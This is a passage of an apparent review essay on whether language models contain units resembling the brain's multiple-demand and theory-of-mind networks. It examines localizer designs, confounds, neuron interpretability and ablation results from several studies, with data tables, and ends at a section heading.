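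The choice of percentage matters for ablation too. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their grammar experiment at three cut-offs, with these average losses of accuracy in percentage points:

| Share of units zeroed | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 15.2 | 12.7 |

At a 5% cut-off, damaging random units is almost as harmful as damaging the selected ones, so a researcher who tried only that cut-off might conclude that the selection barely mattered. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their MD and ToM units only at 1%, and they acknowledge that this may not match the number of units that are specialized. Han and colleagues found similar results for MLP neurons at cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%, so their results depend less on an arbitrary choice.

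Researchers can also check the selection on held-out items. If two halves of the data yield the same units, the selection reflects something stable about the materials and the model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found this stability for grammar, and many of the units for subject-verb agreement also reappeared when they used other collections of sentences. However, the grammatical phenomena with the most stable units were not reliably the ones on which ablation reduced performance most, so a stable set of units may still matter little to what the model does.

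### The dispute over how clean neurons are

MLP neurons may be the better units in principle, but it is still unclear whether each one does one recognizable thing. For several years, most researchers thought they did not. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

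In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover the original examples, now thinks that most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's role expands step by step to cover related inputs. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A neuron in a modern language model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing.

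Later studies support parts of this view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could tell text that activated a neuron from random text 95% of the time. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. In *Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though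 usually not as well as classifiers trained for the purpose.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated the 2.9% test on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold. This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one job, but even with a complete list of those jobs, researchers would still have to work out how a great many neurons act together.

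On balance, the new evidence makes MLP neurons a better starting point for a localizer than residual positions, but a contrast could still mislead. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A localizer that compared religious texts with other texts might select this neuron, although it contributes a name rather than religious content. Taking the magnitude of each response, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, would also merge the positive and negative poles that Cammarata needed to separate.

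Narrowly specialized neurons are also at a disadvantage. Suppose a neuron has a value of 1 on 12 of 240 hard problems and 0 on everything else. It may be essential for those 12, but its t-value is about 3.6, and a neuron that responds slightly more to every hard problem could easily rank above it. A model could therefore handle hard problems with thousands of specialized neurons, while the contrast would mostly select neurons that respond to whatever all the hard problems have in common.

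## What would count as a multiple-demand network in a model

The brain's multiple-demand (MD) network is defined by what all hard problems have in common. *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain* (Duncan, 2010) explains the network's breadth by proposing that people assemble a series of smaller tasks to reach a goal. In this account, MD areas focus on the current step, keep it separate from the others and reorganize quickly when the next one begins. If so, the network should be active in any demanding task, whatever its subject.

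### The criterion in the brain

Most of the early evidence came from averages over groups of people, which can show an overlap between tasks that no individual brain has. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, looked for the overlap within individuals. They used seven tasks, each with a hard and an easy version. In one task, people remembered either eight or four locations on a grid. In another, they named the color of a word's letters, which was harder when the word was the name of a different color. The other tasks included mental arithmetic and remembering number words such as "three" and "six".

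Fedorenko and colleagues located each person's MD regions with one task and measured how those regions responded to the others. Most of the 18 regions responded more to the hard version of at least six of the seven tasks. On average, at least half of the individual voxels in these regions also showed this effect for the six tasks not used to select them. As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure in the temporal poles, which are not part of the MD network. A few voxels there passed the localizer, but the effect disappeared in fresh data and did not extend to any other task. Later, *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain* found that the hard-over-easy contrast identified almost identical areas whether people saw or heard the material.

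To count as multiple-demand, the same voxels in the same person must therefore respond more to the harder version of many dissimilar tasks, and most of the brain must not. A single task can locate candidate voxels, but it can't show that they respond this way across tasks.

The localizer in the 2013 study was the language localizer in reverse. People read sentences or non-words and then said whether a particular item had appeared. This was harder with non-words (80.3% correct, against 84.5% for sentences), so Fedorenko and colleagues looked for voxels that responded more to non-words. They cautioned that this might not be the best contrast and recommended combining two or more tasks. The later study of reading under six task conditions supported their caution, finding that the MD network responded to sentences and non-words alike.

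### The same test for a model

A model would meet the criterion if the same units responded more strongly to hard problems than to easy ones in areas such as arithmetic, memory, spatial tasks and logic. Some of the human tasks are already verbal and would need little adaptation, but a grid of locations would have to be converted into a description or a list of coordinates.

Suppose researchers ran four such tests on LLaMA-3.1-8B and each time kept the top 1%, which is 1,310 units. If the four selections were independent, any two would share about 13 units, and all four would share about 0.001 on average. Even a few dozen units common to all four would be far more than expected by chance. Those units might still have nothing to do with difficulty, because if the hard problems were longer in every task, units that respond to length would pass all four tests. Researchers could guard against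 this by reversing such differences in some tasks, for example by padding the easy memory lists with filler until they were longer than the hard ones.

Researchers would also have to look at individual units. If a third of the selected units responded only to hard sums, a third only to long lists and a third only to hard spatial problems, the average response would rise in every task even though no single unit responded to all three. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* discusses the same ambiguity in the brain, where a region may handle many tasks because its individual neurons do, or because it contains separate groups of specialized neurons. The 2013 study couldn't distinguish these possibilities because each voxel combines signals from so many neurons. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys suggest that many neurons adapt to the current task.

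Requiring every unit to pass every test is thus a stricter standard than fMRI has shown human brains to meet. But testing only the average is too lenient for a model, because pooling the units for four unrelated tasks could produce a set whose average passes all four tests. If the units were individually specialized, researchers would need other evidence that they work together before calling them a network.

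### Whether logic belongs among the tasks

Recent brain studies make logic a doubtful choice for one of the tasks. In Kean and colleagues' study, the MD network did not respond more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones, and the two differed only in the deduction they required. In the easy form, people learn that if a block is large then it is not yellow, and that the block is large, and they judge whether it follows that the block is not yellow. In the hard form, they learn the same rule and that the block is yellow, and they have to work backwards to conclude that it is not large. Other frontal and parietal areas responded more to the hard form, and the MD network responded more to hard visual pattern problems than to easy ones.

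*A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* identifies a set of frontal areas, distinct from the MD network, that respond during deduction, rule-finding, visual pattern problems, multiplication and division. So even in people, two networks respond to some of the same reasoning tasks, and a difficult mathematics problem may engage the formal reasoning network.

Other research appears to disagree. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, combined results from 38 articles and found frontal and parietal activity during deduction, including in areas where the MD network lies. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* also places formal logic in a fronto-parietal network. But Wang and colleagues compared deduction with a baseline, and the two differ in much more than difficulty, since deduction also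 requires people to read the premises, hold them in mind and choose an answer. Kean and colleagues' comparison tests the MD criterion better because both conditions required all three. Pooling locations from many studies, as Wang and colleagues did, can also make two neighboring networks look like one.

A model's units could therefore still be a good counterpart of the MD network if they responded to hard sums, long lists and hard spatial problems but not to the difficulty of syllogisms. Rule-finding would be a fairer logic task, because the human network does respond to it.

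### What "harder" means for a model

People spend more time and effort on harder problems. An ordinary transformer does almost the same amount of computation for every token, except that attention covers more text as the input grows. LLaMA-3.1-8B sends each token of "7 + 15" and each token of "151 + 192" through the same 32 blocks. A unit may take a higher value on one problem than on the other, but that doesn't mean the model as a whole is doing more work, the way more neural firing does in a brain region.

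Error rate is the simplest substitute, and it is one of the two measures that neuroscientists use to check that their hard condition is hard. It has to come from the model under study, because a problem that people find difficult may be easy for a model, and vice versa. If the model answers perfectly in both conditions, or guesses in both, its error rate gives no evidence that one is harder for it.

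Answer uncertainty is more fine-grained. When a model chooses among four options, its uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability it gives to each option. Probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an uncertainty of about 0.24 bits, while 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give about 1.85, close to the maximum of 2. This yields a value for every problem, even those that the model gets right. However, a model can be confidently wrong, and it can be uncertain when nothing is difficult, as when it continues "My favorite color is". A unit that tracks uncertainty might also be a confidence signal that contributes nothing to solving the problem.

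A third option, for reasoning models, is the length of the intermediate steps they write before answering. These models spend more computation on some problems than on others because they write more tokens. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared this length with human reaction times in four kinds of reasoning. Models wrote more on problems that took people longer, both within a task and across tasks. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, extended the finding to problems that require inferring an explanation. The difficulty of these problems is not apparent from their logical form, so a model would have trouble imitating effort by recognizing the type of problem. People and models also tended to make similar errors.

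This is the best evidence so far that difficulty means something similar for people and models, though researchers disagree about what the length of a model's written reasoning measures. Critics asked in published replies whether the written steps are partly a performance, and de Varda and colleagues answered that the length can track human mental effort even if the steps aren't a faithful record. The McGovern Institute, where the research was done, reported that the steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, which led the researchers to suspect that the real computation happens elsewhere in the model. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget of two of OpenAI's open models did not change how closely their effort matched people's. It also describes token count as a coarse measure of computation.

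Differences in response length can mislead a localizer. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens for an easy problem and 2,000 for a hard one. A unit with a value of 0.5 on every token would sum to 100 for the easy problem and 1,000 for the hard one, so it would pass the test, as would every other constantly active unit. Its average would be 0.5 for both. Averaging is the sensible choice, but it discards the extra computation that made length attractive as a measure. Length is therefore more useful for sorting problems into hard and easy than for measuring what units do. The localizer can then compare each unit's activity on hard and easy problems at matched points, such as the last token of each question.

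### The arithmetic localizer and its confounds

AlKhamissi and colleagues based their MD localizer on a human test in which hard sums have answers above 20, such as 18 + 5, and easy ones have answers below 10, such as 4 + 2. They made the problems somewhat more demanding, with 100 hard problems that used two numbers between 100 and 200, with addition and subtraction equally likely, and 100 easy problems that used two numbers between 1 and 20. They averaged each unit's response over all tokens in the prompt, then selected the top 1% of units.

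The hard and easy problems differ in ways unrelated to effort. Three-digit numbers appear in all of the hard problems and none of the easy ones. The description includes subtraction only for the hard problems, so the minus sign may also distinguish them. Unless the researchers put the larger number first when subtracting, about a quarter of the hard problems have negative answers.

The difference in token count between hard and easy prompts depends on the model. LLaMA-3 can store up to three digits in one token, so "151" and "7" each take one, while LLaMA-2 splits numbers into single digits. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' examples, the hard prompt asks for 151 + 192 and the easy one for 7 + 15. Both include the answer, so LLaMA-2 would have nine digit tokens in the hard prompt and five in the easy one. If each prompt also has ten other tokens, a unit with a value of 1 on digits and 0 on other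 tokens would average 0.47 on the hard prompt and 0.33 on the easy one. A difference this regular would give the unit a very high t-value, and it would count as an MD unit just because it detects digits.

Including the answer causes another problem, because the model never has to produce it. The model may well calculate the sum just before the answer appears, since it still predicts each token from the ones before it. But that is only a few positions out of 15 or 20, and the average weights every position equally, so the localizer mostly measures how the model reads numbers. The selected units clustered in particular layers more than the ToM units did, but that would also happen if they detected digits or large numbers.

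The arithmetic task in the 2013 brain study would avoid several of these problems. People started with a number from 11 to 30 and added three more numbers, each between 2 and 4 in the easy version and between 6 and 8 in the hard version. "21 + 3 + 2 + 4" and "21 + 7 + 8 + 6" have the same number of digits and the same operations, and the answer always has two digits. The hard version still uses larger digits, so a researcher would also want a second task without numbers.

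### Effects of ablating the selected units

To test the units, AlKhamissi and colleagues used MATH, a set of mathematics problems with five difficulty levels. Their version had 4,914 four-option questions, so guessing would score about 25%. They predicted that if a model had an MD network, ablating it would reduce performance more on harder questions. They saw this pattern in three models (Phi-3.5, Gemma-1.1-7B and LLaMA-2-13B) and less clearly in the other seven.

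The table compares the easiest and hardest levels. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss means that the score rose.

| Model | Intact, level 1 (%) | Intact, level 5 (%) | MD loss, level 1 | MD loss, level 5 | Random loss, level 1 | Random loss, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 52.3 | 31.9 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 | −3.8 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct | 40.0 | 35.9 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
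| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 25.3 | 29.3 | −2.8 | 5.5 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.1 | 34.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.0 | 39.2 | 2.8 | −1.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.3 | 35.6 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 24.4 | 29.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 23.5 | 23.9 | −4.4 | −0.2 | −3.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.5 | 56.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
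| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.5 | 47.3 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 9.8 |

Phi-3.5, which shows by far the largest effect, contradicts the prediction that losses grow as problems get harder. It lost 14.0 points at level 1, then 9.2, 6.6, 6.7 and 4.6 at levels 2 to 5. Gemma's losses show no trend. LLaMA-2-13B fits the prediction only because it was already guessing at level 1, so its score could not fall there. From level 2 to level 5, its losses were 7.4, 5.3, 3.9 and 5.5 points, so they didn't grow with difficulty.

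In all three models, ablating the MD units reduced accuracy on the hard problems more than ablating random units did. This is a weaker claim than the original prediction, and it also holds for Mistral-7B, whose losses relative to random ablation were −0.9, −0.8, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.7 points at levels 1 to 5. AlKhamissi and colleagues were looking for this pattern and did not list Mistral, but the effect is tiny. Judging from the percentages, there were 430 questions at level 1 and 1,288 at level 5, so a single score has a standard error of about two points at level 1 and a little over one at level 5.

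Phi's results fit the prediction better if its losses are measured as a share of its score above chance. Guessing scores 25%, so Phi had only about 7 points to lose at level 5, compared with 27 at level 1. It lost 51% of those points at level 1 and 66% at level 5. Compared with random ablation, the shares are 46% and 78%. But Phi was so close to chance at level 5 that an error of one or two points would change the share a great deal, and AlKhamissi and colleagues stated their prediction in terms of the drop in performance, not the proportion lost. Since nobody chose this scale in advance, the result is at best a reason to repeat the test on a model with much higher scores.

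Another weakness of the MATH levels is that most of these models' accuracy barely fell at the higher levels. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 40.0% at level 1 and 39.2% at level 5, and LLaMA-3.2-3B did slightly better at level 5. Phi was the only one of the ten models whose accuracy fell by more than seven points, so judged by error rate, the experiment compared hard and easy problems only in Phi.

Across all five levels, ablating the MD units lowered the ten models' scores by 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.8 for random units. Without Phi, the figures are 2.6 and 2.1. In four models, ablating random units lowered scores more. Qwen2.5-3B lost about 9 points whichever units the researchers ablated. The case for MD units in these models therefore rests mainly on Phi, where the selected units clearly matter for answering MATH questions. The experiment can't show whether they matter because the questions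 are difficult, because they are mathematical, or because the set includes outliers that any task would need.

### A difficulty network or a mathematics network

A set of units could be essential for mathematics but unrelated to difficulty in general. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary the subject and the difficulty separately, as in the factorial designs that Friston and colleagues recommended for brain studies.

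| Test | If the units track difficulty | If the units serve mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hard sums compared with easy sums | Stronger response to hard sums | Possibly stronger response to hard sums |
| Long word lists compared with short ones | Stronger response to long lists | No difference |
| Easy sums compared with equally easy questions in words | No difference | Stronger response to sums |
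| Ablation, tested on easy sums | Small loss | Large loss |
| Ablation, tested on hard problems without numbers | Large loss | Small loss |

AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units using sums and tested them on mathematics, which covers only the top row and part of the fourth. They acknowledge that a single benchmark is not comprehensive. Phi's large loss on the easiest problems looks more like damage to a mathematics network than to a difficulty network. However, level 1 of MATH is much harder than 7 + 15, and damage to Phi's general ability to choose among four options could produce the same loss.

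Fedorenko and colleagues warned about the reverse mistake in brain research. A neuroscientist who compares complicated grammar with simple grammar may find activity near the MD network and conclude that the area processes grammar, when it is only responding to effort. Their remedy was to add a demanding task unrelated to the subject of the study. The same remedy would work for language models and would require little more than a list of words for the model to remember.

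Later studies differ in which of these networks they could have found. Jamaa and colleagues set out to find MD units but, like AlKhamissi and colleagues, judged them by performance on mathematics. The paper on Topo-Omni, a model trained so that its units form regions, contrasted mathematics with stories, a contrast that would pick out a mathematics network even if every problem were easy. Han and colleagues found a cluster of neurons shared by formal-reasoning tasks, and its closest counterpart in people may be the abstract-reasoning network rather than the MD network.

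## What would count as a theory-of-mind network in a model

The MD network responds to hard problems on any subject, whereas the theory-of-mind (ToM) network responds to one subject, people's mental states. Its counterpart in a model would be a set of units that respond more to tasks that require inferring what someone believes, wants or intends than to equally complicated tasks that involve no minds. Ablating those units should also reduce performance more on the first kind of task than on the second. Both results therefore depend heavily on the choice of the second task.

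### False beliefs and false photographs

The usual control is a story about an outdated picture or document. In 2003, Saxe and Kanwisher used such stories alongside stories about mistaken beliefs. Dodell-Feder and colleagues published a short version in 2011, with ten stories of each kind. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave those stories to language models.

In one of the belief stories, the Garcia family leaves a game at 3–3 because they expect the rain to postpone it. While they are on the subway, the rain stops, and the game ends 5–3. The reader must say whether the family arrives home believing the score is 5–3. In one of the control stories, books from the early 1900s describe a country's booming economy, and soon afterwards a plague causes a depression. The reader must say whether novels from the early 1900s portray the country as wealthy. Researchers call the control stories "false-photograph"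 stories, although some are about maps, signs or, as here, books.

Both stories describe a situation, change it, and ask about a version that is now out of date. Subtracting one condition from the other should therefore cancel the activity involved in reading a story, remembering two versions of events and setting the current one aside. In people, the ToM network still shows a strong response after the subtraction, which is the main reason to think it does something specific to minds.

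The subtraction leaves other differences between the stories. The belief story is about people, while the control story is about books, and only the belief story contains words such as "expecting" and "believing". A unit that responded to any mention of a family would pass the test. Other experiments have addressed this problem in the brain. Saxe and Kanwisher's materials also included descriptions of people and objects, and the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes does not respond to descriptions of someone's appearance. The same may not be true of units in a model, and AlKhamissi and colleagues used only the belief and photograph stories.

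They also supplied the answer and averaged each unit's response over the whole prompt, as in their MD localizer. About a third of the prompt's roughly 100 tokens are an instruction about pressing buttons, and only a few tokens come after the question has made the family's belief relevant. As with the sums, the average therefore mostly measures how a unit responds while the model reads the prompt.

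### Why ten stories are enough for a brain

Ten stories per condition is a normal number for a human participant. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, most participants completed two 262-second scans, each with five stories per condition. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* pooled data from people who saw an average of 13 stories per condition, though a few saw only five.

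The small number of stories is enough partly because each one yields several measurements. *Left-Hemisphere Cortical Language Regions Respond Equally to Observed Dialogue and Monologue* describes a version in which a story stays on the screen for ten seconds and the question for four, and a scanner typically records the whole brain about every two seconds. More importantly, the effect is large and occurs in solid patches. In *Taking common ground into account*, the contrast produced clusters of about 2,000 to 5,000 voxels, with t-values of up to 10. Researchers also know where to look. *A role for the medial temporal lobe subsystem in guiding prosociality* counted voxels as part of the right-hand junction only if they passed a threshold, adjoined one another in a group of more than ten, and lay in the expected place, and noise would rarely meet all three conditions.

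Units in a model have no expected location or meaningful neighbours to help identify the real ToM units, and with only ten stories per condition, many units get high t-values by chance. A unit that truly responded one standard deviation more to belief stories than to control stories would miss the top 1% more often than not. With 100 stories per condition, its t-value would be about 7. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that their ToM units were more scattered across layers than their language or MD units, and suggest that the small number of stories may be the reason.

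### Effects of ablating the ToM units

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the selected units on ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object from one container to another. A second character either sees the move or is away, and the model has to predict where that character will look for the object. The test included 231 false-belief questions, about characters who missed the move, and 389 true-belief questions, about characters who saw it. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

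Accuracy on the false-belief questions alone can be very misleading, because the right answer is always the old location. A model that always chose the old location would get every one right without considering anyone's beliefs, but it would get every true-belief question wrong. Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 100 removes this bias. If the two options are always the old and the new location, the result is how much more often the model chooses the old location on false-belief questions than on true-belief questions. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that ignores what the character saw scores 0, whichever location it prefers. This measure appears in the table as discrimination, and accuracy is in percent.

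| Model | False belief: intact | ToM units ablated | Random units ablated | Discrimination: intact | ToM units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 45.0 | 26.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 44.3 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 56.3 | 39.8 | 45.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 32.0 | 19.3 | 17.9 |
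| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 37.0 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 33.6 | 7.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | −3.8 | −4.7 | 1.1 |

The models show strong biases even before ablation. Qwen2.5-7B answers almost all the false-belief questions correctly but only 41.7% of the true-belief questions, because it usually chooses the old location. LLaMA-3.2-3B has the opposite bias. Discrimination is close to zero in LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon, so these three models can't do the task, and ablating their units can't show which ones the task needs.

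AlKhamissi and colleagues report a ToM network in four of the ten models. The first four models in the table stand out on false-belief accuracy, which fell 14 to 16 points when the researchers ablated the ToM units and only 4 to 10 when they ablated random ones. But in LLaMA-2-13B, random ablation reduced discrimination between true-belief and false-belief situations slightly more than ToM ablation did. The two ablations pushed the model towards different answers, with random ablation mostly lowering accuracy on true beliefs, from 68.4% to 58.0%, and ToM ablation mostly lowering accuracy on false ones.

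The gap in discrimination is 12 points for Mistral, about 8 for Gemma and about 5 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so only Mistral's result is fairly convincing. In Phi, ToM and random ablation had almost identical effects. In Qwen2.5-3B, random ablation was far worse, so the ToM localizer missed some units that matter a great deal for these questions. Across all ten models, average discrimination fell from 29.8 to 19.9 with ToM ablation and to 20.2 with random ablation. Without Qwen2.5-3B, the averages after ablation are 18.4 for ToM and 21.7 for random.

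Ablating 2% of units strengthened Mistral's result. After ToM ablation, its false-belief accuracy fell to 40.3%, compared with 66.7% after random ablation, and its discrimination fell to 12.2, compared with 33.2. Its true-belief accuracy rose to 72.0%, so it now tended to answer with the object's actual location, whatever the character had seen. But in Qwen2.5-7B, discrimination was lower after random ablation (19.2) than after ToM ablation (39.7).

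Some units in Mistral matter more than most for false-belief questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't test whether the model could still answer matched questions about photographs without them, so these units may do something more general. Jamaa and colleagues later found that removing units picked by a mathematics localizer often harmed theory-of-mind performance more than removing units picked by the theory-of-mind localizer.

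### Four localizers and 1,400 stories

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, fixed several of these weaknesses. They asked whether models use the same machinery for theory of mind (ToM) and for pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or an indirect request. They first tested 48 models on 22 ToM datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.68), and ToM scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. Differences in general reasoning ability could still explain these results, so the researchers also ran localizers and ablations.

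They built four localizers, each based on a published brain study:

- LatentBeliefs compares stories about false beliefs and desires with outdated photographs, descriptions of people, descriptions of other things, and events with a hidden physical cause.
- CommunicativeIntent compares deceptive and ironic remarks with literal and meaningless ones.
- GameBeliefs uses stories about games in which players divide or invest money. It compares questions about what a player was thinking with questions about how much money the player ends up with.
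- MoralIntent compares people who knowingly harm someone else with people who come to harm through their own decision.

These comparisons use 14 kinds of story, and GPT-5 wrote 100 new examples of each, modelled on the originals. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the new stories statistically resembled the originals in every condition except the descriptions of people. Nobody has tested the new stories on people in a scanner. The researchers measured each unit at the last token before the answer, when the model should have computed its answer, rather than averaging over the prompt.

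They selected units in two ways. The simple method calculates one t-value for all the target stories against all the control stories. The minimum-statistic method compares each kind of target story with each kind of control story, which makes eight comparisons for LatentBeliefs, and keeps the lowest t-value. This helps exclude units that only distinguish people from objects. For example, a unit that responds to any story with people in it might have a t-value of 8 for false beliefs against photographs but only 0.5 for false beliefs against descriptions of people. The simple method could still select this unit, but the minimum-statistic method would reject it because its lowest t-value would be 0.5 at most.

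Tsvilodub and colleagues ranked units by the absolute value of the statistic, which may weaken both methods because a unit that responded much less to belief stories than to control stories could rank near the top. With the minimum statistic, one strongly negative comparison would be enough to rank a unit that high, unless the significance test had already excluded such units. The two methods shared 50% of their units for LatentBeliefs and 66% for CommunicativeIntent, and the ablations showed no reliable difference between the methods.

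Unlike AlKhamissi and colleagues, they required units to pass a corrected significance test and kept at most 1% of the model. They also checked the selection on held-out stories in ten rounds. As a group, the units selected by the simple methods distinguished the two conditions in at least eight rounds, but those selected by the minimum-statistic methods did so in only five to seven.

As a control, they ablated an equal number of the least selective units, those with t-values closest to zero. This guarantees that the control set contains no ToM units, whereas a random sample might include some. But it may also make it easier for ablating the ToM units to show a larger effect than the control. Units that hardly distinguish one kind of story from another may contribute less to reading stories in general, in which case ablating almost any other set would do more harm.

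The experiment covered 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and eight localizers, counting the different selection methods and combinations. For each model, the researchers used 19 to 24 ToM and pragmatics datasets on which it scored above chance, plus two tests of general language ability. They made six predictions, with these results across all models and localizers:

| Prediction | Estimate | 95% interval | Did it hold? |
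|---|---|---|---|
| ToM ablation lowers ToM scores | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Yes |
| It lowers them more than control ablation does | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | Yes |
| ToM ablation lowers pragmatics scores | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | Yes |
| It lowers them more than control ablation does | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Yes |
| ToM ablation doesn't lower general language scores | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | No clear loss |
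| It lowers pragmatics scores more than general language scores | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | No |

Ablating the ToM units lowered ToM scores by an estimated 0.25, only 0.06 more than the control ablation did. The control ablation, which zeroed the units least related to theory of mind, must therefore have lowered scores by about 0.19, or about three-quarters as much. These estimates come from a regression that normally works in log-odds. On that scale, a model that scored 65% would lose about 6 percentage points from a drop of 0.25 and 1.4 points from a drop of 0.06.

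The fifth result is weaker than it looks because the interval for general language extends to 0.35. The data are therefore compatible with a larger loss on general language than on ToM tasks. The experiment did not establish the selective loss described in the sixth prediction, which would distinguish a ToM network from units necessary for everything the model does.

The averages also hide large differences between localizers. This table shows how much more harm ToM ablation did than control ablation, so a negative number means control ablation did more harm.

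| Localizer | Extra loss on ToM (95% interval) | Extra loss on pragmatics (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.63) |
| LatentBeliefs, simple | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) |
| LatentBeliefs, minimum statistic | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.28) |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, minimum statistic | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.09) | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.03) |
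| All four, simple | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) |
| CommunicativeIntent, simple | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) |
| MoralIntent | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.05) |
| CommunicativeIntent, minimum statistic | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.13 (−0.26 to −0.01) |

Without GameBeliefs, the average extra loss on ToM tasks would be about zero. GameBeliefs is also the only localizer whose units clearly mattered for general language, with an estimated loss of 0.36 (interval 0.06 to 0.64). This may be because its two conditions use the same stories and differ only in the question and the possible answers. In one example, the model completes either "Ben evidently believes that" with a clause or "Ben will now have" with a sum of money. A unit that tracked whether a clause or a number comes next would look highly selective at the last token before the answer,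 and losing such units could harm many tasks.

LatentBeliefs provides better evidence. Ablating the units its simple version selected harmed ToM tasks more than the control ablation did, without clearly impairing general language. LatentBeliefs is also the localizer closest to the one neuroscientists use, now with 100 stories per condition. CommunicativeIntent should have been the most relevant to pragmatics but had no extra effect on it, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling.

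In 13 of the models, they also tested analogies and entity tracking, a task that involved tracking the contents of several boxes. With most localizers, including LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs, ablating the ToM units harmed entity tracking more than it harmed ToM or pragmatics. It harmed analogies less. Tracking the contents of boxes doesn't involve beliefs, so these units are not specific to reasoning about minds.

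### Reading minds or tracking who knows what

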